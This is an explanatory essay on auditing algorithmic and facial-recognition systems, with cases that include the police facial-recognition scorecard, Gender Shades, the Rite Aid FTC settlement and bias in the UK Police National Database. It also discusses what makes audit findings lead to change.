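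Some experiments would also be wrong to run. Lam and colleagues point out that nobody could ethically make judges use different risk scores in real bail hearings to see how their decisions changed. Auditors of courts and police forces usually have to rely on other evidence.

### A scorecard for police facial recognition

*A Sociotechnical Audit* (Radiya-Dixit, 2022), from the University of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, examined three trials of facial recognition by police in England and Wales. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police each used live cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist. In the third trial, South Wales officers used a mobile phone app to identify people.

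Radiya-Dixit wrote 41 yes-or-no questions, drawing on UK law, government guidance, earlier research and conversations with 35 people from the police, government, universities and campaign groups. One question is whether the police have proved that less intrusive methods would not work. Another is whether an ethics committee can veto the project. A "yes" scores one point. The auditor uses only public information, and an answer the public cannot find scores zero.

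| Subject | Questions | South Wales, live cameras (2017–2019) | London, live cameras (2016–2019) | South Wales, phone app (2021–2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standards | 19 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Technical reliability | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Human decision-making | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Expertise and oversight | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **41** | **3** | **1** | **7** |

The explanations behind the scores are more informative than the totals. South Wales Police had used live cameras at a peaceful protest against the arms trade without assessing whether they might deter people from protesting. The force had an ethics committee, but 63% of those who attended its meetings belonged to the force. The Metropolitan Police often cited accuracy tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had used clear, standardised photographs, whereas street cameras often capture poor images.

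The audit also explains how an accurate false positive rate can mislead. Police forces often report this rate, which here means the share of everyone scanned whom the system wrongly matches. Suppose cameras scan 10,000 people and produce ten matches, seven of them wrong. The false positive rate is only 0.07%, but 70% of the matches are wrong. In the live trials, only 24% of matches in South Wales and 19% in London were correct.

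Officers reviewed the matches before acting, which removed many errors. Of the matches that officers accepted and then checked with the person, 69% were correct in South Wales but only 36% in London. An auditor who tested only the software would not have known how many errors the officers caught or missed.

The scores have several weaknesses. In 2020, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition was unlawful. Radiya-Dixit based many of the legal questions on that judgment and then applied them to the same police trial, so it was almost certain to score badly. The questions also carry equal weight, so a force gains as much by making its documents accessible as by proving that it needs the technology. Radiya-Dixit acknowledges this and states that the findings support a ban on police facial recognition in public places.

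A scorecard like this can show which safeguards the public could verify, but not what the police did in private. It also cannot show that a missing safeguard caused a wrongful stop. Three trials, chosen partly because they were well known, do not represent every force in the country. Another auditor could use the same questions on other forces in England and Wales, but would have to rewrite the legal questions for forces elsewhere.

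### Workshops on child-welfare algorithms

Workshops let people raise issues the researchers had not considered, whereas experimenters and scorecard auditors decide in advance what to ask. *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) describes workshops that researchers held in the United States in 2018 about algorithms that help child-welfare agencies decide which families need attention. The 83 participants included families who had dealt with the agencies, agency employees and people who provide services to families.

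Much of the participants' discomfort with algorithms came from their distrust of the existing child-welfare system. A more accurate algorithm would not remove that distrust. Brown and colleagues recommend more transparency and better communication.

Offers of support can be hard to communicate well. *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020) reports that participants approved of offering young mothers support such as home visits. But they saw it as a threat if an agency told a mother that women like her had a one-in-five chance of having their child removed. They completely opposed any mention of a statistical tool when the agency made the offer.

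An accuracy test would not have revealed this problem, which could exist even if the one-in-five figure were correct. If an agency says nothing about the tool, the mother may accept help she needs, but, like many of the people Rotterdam investigated, she has no chance to challenge her score. The workshops revealed this conflict, but an agency or a legislature would have to resolve it.

Researchers cannot use 83 selected participants to estimate how many families share a view, and what people say in a workshop may differ from what they would do. Workshops also cannot show that an algorithm caused a particular decision. Studies in other places and with other methods can fill some of these gaps. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022) draws on seven more workshops, with 35 people who worked in child protection or had personal experience of it.

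*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) is an ethnography of how caseworkers at one agency used algorithms in their daily work. An ethnography can reveal practices that nobody would think to mention in a workshop. This one covered only the caseworkers' side, however, and the researchers warn that policies vary widely between states. They cite another study in which parents considered the algorithms punitive and unsupportive.

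### Slow, costly and hard to standardise

Lam and colleagues acknowledge that studying people takes longer than studying an algorithm, and they recommend that future experiments last four weeks or more. Critics object that such work takes too long, and developers may replace a model before the results appear, as they did with the models in the medical study. However, a finding about people can remain useful after the model is replaced. If patients leave out important symptoms, that will be a problem for the next chatbot too. An auditor can run quick capability tests on every new version and repeat the slower studies less often. A four-week study is also practical for a city that expects to use a benefits tool for years.

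Cost varies greatly with the design. Lam and colleagues paid participants $10 for each of three steps (joining, the first survey and the final survey) and $0.25 for a short eligibility questionnaire. Based on how many people completed each step, they paid participants about $11,000 in total. The researchers' time, including the work of building the software, probably cost far more. Wallach and colleagues write that people who lack the time or money to consult social scientists can still use their framework. This is true, but a team that consults nobody is more likely to miss something like "inspirational".

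The AI Now Institute warned about the burden on researchers and communities. Cheaper methods would reduce that burden but not remove it. A law or purchasing contract could shift it to the operator by requiring the operator to pay for a study that someone else designs.

AI Now's complaint about vagueness is often fair, but its 2023 claim that broader evaluations had "failed to make the leap from theory to practice" was too sweeping even then. The same report lists the police facial-recognition audit among outside audits that had been pivotal in building campaigns against AI harms.

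Auditors can also standardise their process without using the same measure for every system. Kim and colleagues wrote a set of interview questions, a table of good practices and a report template, and tried them on two very different systems: a private company's tool for labelling business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing resources. They report early evidence that the process found problems specific to each system. However, they tested their own method on only two cases, and they say it needs larger and longer studies.

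Software can also make studies easier to repeat. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) used Lam and colleagues' method to study how people responded to different versions of their Twitter/X timeline. But the approach depends on what browsers allow. Lam and colleagues warned that Google's announced changes to Chrome might stop extensions like theirs from replacing adverts.

### A checklist with different questions

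The police audit was a checklist, although Radiya-Dixit warns users not to treat it as one. Radiya-Dixit chose the yes-or-no format to get consistent results from different auditors and to compare police forces, much as a conformity auditor would. A force could learn to score well by appointing a committee and publishing more documents, so Radiya-Dixit says that a good score does not justify using the technology.

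The difference from a narrow conformity audit is therefore in the questions, not the format. New York's hiring law requires impact ratios but no assessment of whether the employer needs the software. The police scorecard covers whether facial recognition is necessary, whether the public can influence its use, and whether people it harms can get redress.

Even when an audit asks good questions, someone must have the power to act on the answers. Radiya-Dixit's audit could expose missing safeguards but could not require the police to add them. London's ethics panel could only advise the Metropolitan Police, whereas the Court of Appeal could rule South Wales Police's use of live cameras unlawful. People can sometimes gain such power by organising. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* describes how parents and teachers in St Paul, Minnesota, blocked an algorithm meant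 to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system.

The Metropolitan Police still uses live facial recognition. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) quotes the force's claim that, at some settings, its system shows no statistically significant difference in performance between demographic groups. If this is true, it is an improvement, but it is relevant to at most two of the 41 questions. The same paper points out that even an unbiased system can burden some communities more than others, depending on where the police put the cameras.

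## What happens after an audit reports

The Metropolitan Police could keep using live facial recognition after Radiya-Dixit's audit because nobody had both the power and the duty to act on the findings.

### Routes from a finding to a consequence

If an auditor proves that the housing-benefit tool ranks people with two surnames too high, the quickest outcome is for the vendor to voluntarily correct how the tool matches names. A vendor is likely to do this if the repair is cheap and the fault is embarrassing. It has much less reason to act voluntarily if the auditor finds that the tool isn't worth its licence fee.

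If the vendor does nothing, the auditor can publish the findings. Publicity has no legal force, but it can worry customers, staff and politicians. Microsoft, for instance, withdrew a dataset of celebrities' faces after a *Financial Times* investigation. As a customer, the city can also withhold payment, refuse to renew the contract or buy a different tool.

Regulators and courts can compel a change. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. In Idaho, the ACLU obtained an injunction against welfare cuts that an algorithm had set for people with developmental disabilities. Legal pressure can also end the use of a system. According to Birhane and colleagues, who collected these examples, the non-profit law firm Foxglove helped overturn an algorithm that had decided A-level exam grades and stop another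 that the UK Home Office used to sort visa applications.

Kun separates the sanction from a further step, in which the developer updates the system, because accountability is meant to improve future conduct. A fine punishes the company, but it doesn't protect the next person the system assesses unless the system also changes.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The clearest before-and-after evidence comes from *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested face-analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that classified people in photographs as men or women. Darker-skinned faces made up as little as 5% of some widely used test sets, so the researchers assembled a new set from photographs of members of parliament. About 45% of the people in it were women and 46% had darker skin.

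All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the paper to the companies in December 2017 with the names removed, and named all three publicly in February 2018. Computer-security researchers similarly give a company time to fix a flaw before announcing it.

For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. They divided the faces into four groups by gender and skin type. The "gap" in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest group error rates.

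| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

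In 2018 all five products still did worst on darker-skinned women. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of them, Kairos's 22.5% and IBM's 17.0%.

The audit probably caused much of the improvement at the companies it named. IBM and Microsoft referred to *Gender Shades* when they released their new versions, and error rates fell most for the group the audit had shown to be worst served. But the whole industry might have been improving at the time, and there were no 2017 figures for Amazon or Kairos to check this against.

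A rough calculation makes that explanation less likely. Of the three named companies, IBM had the smallest drop in its error rate for darker-skinned women, at 17.7 percentage points. To have improved as much, Amazon's software would have had to misclassify about 49% of these women in 2017, barely better than random guessing, and Kairos's about 40%, worse than any of the named companies. The unnamed companies therefore probably improved less, if they improved at all.

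This still does not prove that naming a company made the difference. Raji and Buolamwini chose the extra companies for specific reasons rather than at random: Amazon because it was promoting its software to police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study. They suspect that the named companies also felt pressure from one another, which is plausible, but the audit cannot test this because it named all three at once. The companies may also have tuned their products to this kind of photograph. They did not have the test set, but they could have rebuilt it from information in the paper.

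The retest also covered only gender classification. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later found large differences between groups in software that matches faces to identities.

Companies also changed how they sold these products. In June 2020, amid protests against racism in the United States, IBM left the facial-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said police could not use its product until Congress passed a law on the technology. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature that guesses gender. The protests were probably the immediate cause of the 2020 decisions, but campaigners and politicians had already cited *Gender Shades* when they called for limits on police use. The audit's largest effect may therefore have been on whether police should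 have the technology, a question it had not tested.

### Which audits lead to change

Few academic audits have had consequences like these. Birhane and colleagues searched the abstracts of 337 of the 341 academic studies in their survey and found a form of the word "accountability" in 56 (17%). The share was 14% for audits of products, models and algorithms, and 33% for the 15 "ecosystem" audits. A word count is a crude measure, since a researcher can want accountability without using the word, but the result fits the survey's wider finding that academics seldom call for change when they report their results.

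The survey also covered six kinds of auditing outside academia and listed the consequences of each.

| Auditors | Consequences the survey found |
|---|---|
| Journalists | Regulatory action, lawsuits, changes to systems |
| Civil-society groups | Lawsuits won, moratoriums, abolition of systems |
| Government bodies | Fines, new standards |
| Law firms | Changes to systems, abolition, forced disclosure of secret contracts |
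| Companies reporting on themselves | Changes to practice, promises of more |
| Consultancies | Mostly unclear |
| Academics | Often unclear; media coverage, occasional changes to systems |

Birhane and colleagues rate journalists' audits as the most effective. One contributed to a settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using a special audience tool for housing adverts. Another helped end the use of a liver transplant allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients.

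The researchers conclude that audits achieve more when they name a particular target and make specific demands, and that an audit's timing and the type of auditor matter less than its goals, scope and communication. Their survey is weak evidence for either claim because they did not measure impact uniformly. They looked for it in audit reports and news stories, and counted outcomes as different as press coverage and a court injunction. Outside academia, they studied mostly prominent organisations, such as ProPublica and The Markup. They could easily have missed an audit that named a company, made precise demands and got no reply. A fairer test would follow every audit from one year for a fixed period and apply the same definition of change to all.

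The claim about auditors also seems to conflict with the table, in which journalists and consultancies have very different records. But the law firms' records give it some support, and an auditor's clients and aims may matter more than its profession. Luminos.Law advises companies on compliance, and the survey found no evident impact from its published work. Foxglove represents people whom a system has harmed, and it has helped to end several systems.

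### Rite Aid: an uninvited audit, then a ban

From 2012 to 2020, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for people it suspected of shoplifting. Reuters journalists audited the chain's use of the technology without being invited. Between October 2019 and July 2020, they visited all 75 Rite Aid stores in Manhattan and central Los Angeles and found the systems in 33, Gizmodo reported. Stores in poorer areas were nearly three times as likely to have the systems as stores in richer ones.

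Rite Aid then switched the cameras off. Fortune (2023) credits the Reuters investigation for the decision. In a statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Rite Aid Drops Facial Recognition Tech*, the company instead cited "a larger industry conversation" and other technology companies' doubts about facial recognition. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had pulled back from the technology weeks earlier, so both explanations may be partly right.

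The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, brought its own case in December 2023. The FTC alleged in its complaint that the system produced thousands of false matches. Employees responded by following customers, searching them, ordering them to leave or calling the police. According to CBS News, an employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, whose mother missed work because the child was so distraught.

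Rite Aid could have found the problem in its own alert logs. The FTC says that over five days the system sent more than 900 alerts for one person's picture, from over 130 stores between New York and Seattle. One person could not have visited all those stores in that time, so some of the alerts must have been false, but the company had no procedure for tracking false matches.

The regulator could also obtain evidence that reporters outside the stores could not see. A statement by Commissioner Bedoya describes an internal presentation on expanding the programme that identified only one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance". According to the complaint, which EFF quotes, about 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas. Stores in those other areas were therefore about six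 times as likely to have the system (60/20 divided by 40/80).

The settlement banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. The company also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. If it used a similar system again, it would have to tell people when it added them to a database or acted against them because of a match, and answer their complaints in writing. It would also have to stop using any system whose risks it could not control.

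This remedy is strong but late. Rite Aid had used the system for eight years, and the FTC acted more than three years after the company stopped. The settlement allowed the company to neither confirm nor deny the charges, and the FTC's announcement mentions no fine and no compensation for customers. Publicity had probably done more than the order to stop the harm. The order added rules for the future and a warning to other retailers, which the campaign group EPIC emphasises in *FTC’s Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*.

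### British police: a correction that lasted a month

The UK's Police National Database lets officers compare a picture of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs. Police make around 25,000 such searches a month. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the search software, which is made by Cognitec, for the Home Office.

Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the facial recognition software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher confidence threshold, so that the software would return only closer matches. This greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. Wilding and Boffey reported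 this, based on internal documents, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

The public did not see the results until December 2025. Quinn, in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, reports how often a search for someone who is not in the database still returns a match. This false positive identification rate was 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

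At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have cut the number with a possible match from about 14,000 to 3,500, and some of the lost matches must have been correct. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that a match is only intelligence, which a trained user and an investigating officer must both check. It also reports that the Home Office has bought a new algorithm, which can run at settings with no significant variation between groups. Police had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, although nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake.

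The data-protection regulator could have weighed these drawbacks, but it had not heard about the bias. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing, given her office's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used the system, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises *Guardian* coverage, the inspectors still found bias in the algorithm. Some investigators did not know that a match was not evidence, and in a few cases officers had relied too heavily on matches. The human checks the Home Office had offered as protection against this bias were therefore unreliable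 too.

The laboratory's finding was as specific as Birhane and colleagues could ask. It concerned a named product and included figures for each group, and police had an immediate remedy that they had already tried. The finding changed little for over a year because the people who received it also wanted the leads. Most of the later pressure came after publication. On 4 November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced an independent watchdog for police use of such technology.

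### Audit-washing

Some organisations use an audit to improve their image, which is worse than ignoring it. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* compares this audit-washing to greenwashing, in which a company claims environmental credit without doing the work. HireVue's press release about its narrow audit is a typical case. The paper warns that a poor audit can be worse than none, because it deflects attention from the harm or even excuses it.

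After a privacy violation, the FTC often requires a company to obtain outside assessments that check its privacy programme against the company's own goals. The legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle found that success in such assessments had little to do with good privacy practice. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which courts had ruled against it in several cases. This is a reason for caution about the Rite Aid order, which also relies on outside assessments, though of information security. The FTC had alleged that Rite Aid was already violating a 2010 order on the same subject.

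An honest and critical audit can serve the same purpose if nobody has to act on it. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil-rights audit from Laura Murphy, a former ACLU official, and the lawyer Megan Cacace. In their final report, published in 2020, they called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised to adopt more of the proposals, but not all. The company had made no binding commitment, and no outside body could demand one. Facebook could still present the audit as evidence that it took civil rights seriously.

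A reader can recognise audit-washing by comparing the company's claim with the audit's scope and looking at what changed afterwards. Facebook's audit would pass the first check but do poorly on the second.

### When a repair makes a system easier to defend

If critics attack a system because it is biased, the operator can sincerely fix the bias and then treat the dispute as over, even if many of the critics objected to the system's use. In response to the bias findings, a Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm had "no statistically significant bias" and that the technology was "gamechanging". Digital-rights groups want more than equal error rates. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) describes a letter in which they set out the minimum human-rights protections they think a law on police facial recognition should contain.

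A fairer system can also harm more people if its use grows. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black people who are not in the database, and the software wrongly matches 55 of them, or 5.5%. If a new algorithm cuts the rate to 0.5% but police search 20 times as often, wrong matches rise to 100. Some growth is likely, because the Home Office commissioned the bias test alongside work to "significantly increase" facial-recognition searching.

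Fixing a problem that an audit finds may also create a new one. After *Gender Shades*, IBM built a more diverse facial-recognition dataset from Flickr photographs, but the people in them had not agreed to be included.

None of this justifies leaving a measured bias in place, because the people whom the software misidentifies would be harmed while others waited for a better argument. Exposing bias also does not always strengthen a system. Microsoft had almost closed the gap in its gender classification by 2018, but in 2020 it still refused to let police use its facial recognition. Auditors can reduce the risk by stating in the report which objections would remain after a repair. For the benefits tool, an auditor could write that correcting the surname fault would not justify suspending payments during investigations.

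### Making findings harder to ignore

Legislators and auditors have tried several ways to make an audit's findings bite. The evidence for each comes mostly from single cases.

Public registers list the systems that an organisation uses, so that people know what they can audit or contest. Their usefulness depends on what organisations report. In 2023 the New York State Comptroller criticised New York City's "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing its own AI. In March 2026 the city's annual list contained a record number of algorithmic tools, but the Comptroller found in a follow-up report that it was still incomplete, partly because agencies decide what to declare. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes both reports. Amsterdam's register has a different weakness, because its entry for Smart Check still contains claims that the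 pilot contradicted. A better register would include each audit's findings and the operator's reply, and someone outside the agency would check it.

Deadlines force an operator to answer. Buolamwini and Gebru gave companies about seven weeks before the first press coverage, and IBM had new results ready for the public release. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that receives an audit opinion other than "positive" must adopt a report within one month that explains how it will carry out the recommendations or justifies not doing so. A platform can meet that deadline with a well-written excuse, however, and a deadline without a penalty is easy to miss. New York City was due to open an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026, but by September it had announced only that the budget included six positions.

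The case for follow-up audits is stronger, because several have caught problems that an operator's own account left out. When IBM tested its updated software, it reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, counting only results in which the software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini counted every face the software classified and measured 17.0%. The police inspectors found weaknesses in checks that the Home Office had relied on, and the New York Comptroller found that the city had only partly carried out the 2023 recommendations. A follow-up should use the original measure so that the results are comparable, but with new test cases, because the developer may have tuned the system to the old ones.

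Follow-up audits do not by themselves force anyone to act. The Comptroller can report that a recommendation is three years old and unfinished, but the city decides whether to finish it. The auditor could discourage delay by agreeing on a consequence in advance. For example, the city's contract for the benefits tool could require that the tool be suspended if a second audit still found the surname fault after six months.

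Rights of appeal let affected people act without waiting for a regulator, but only if they know the system was used. Rite Aid told employees not to reveal that it used facial recognition, so a customer it had wrongly accused could hardly dispute the match. The FTC's order required the company to notify customers and to answer their complaints in writing. New York City still has no formal process for complaints about the AI its agencies use, although the new office is supposed to create one.

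An appeal normally corrects one decision, so the organisation also needs a rule for when appeals trigger a review of the system. If ten families with two surnames win their appeals in a year, the city could require the vendor to find the common cause. Otherwise each family has to win its own case while the tool keeps flagging others for the same reason.
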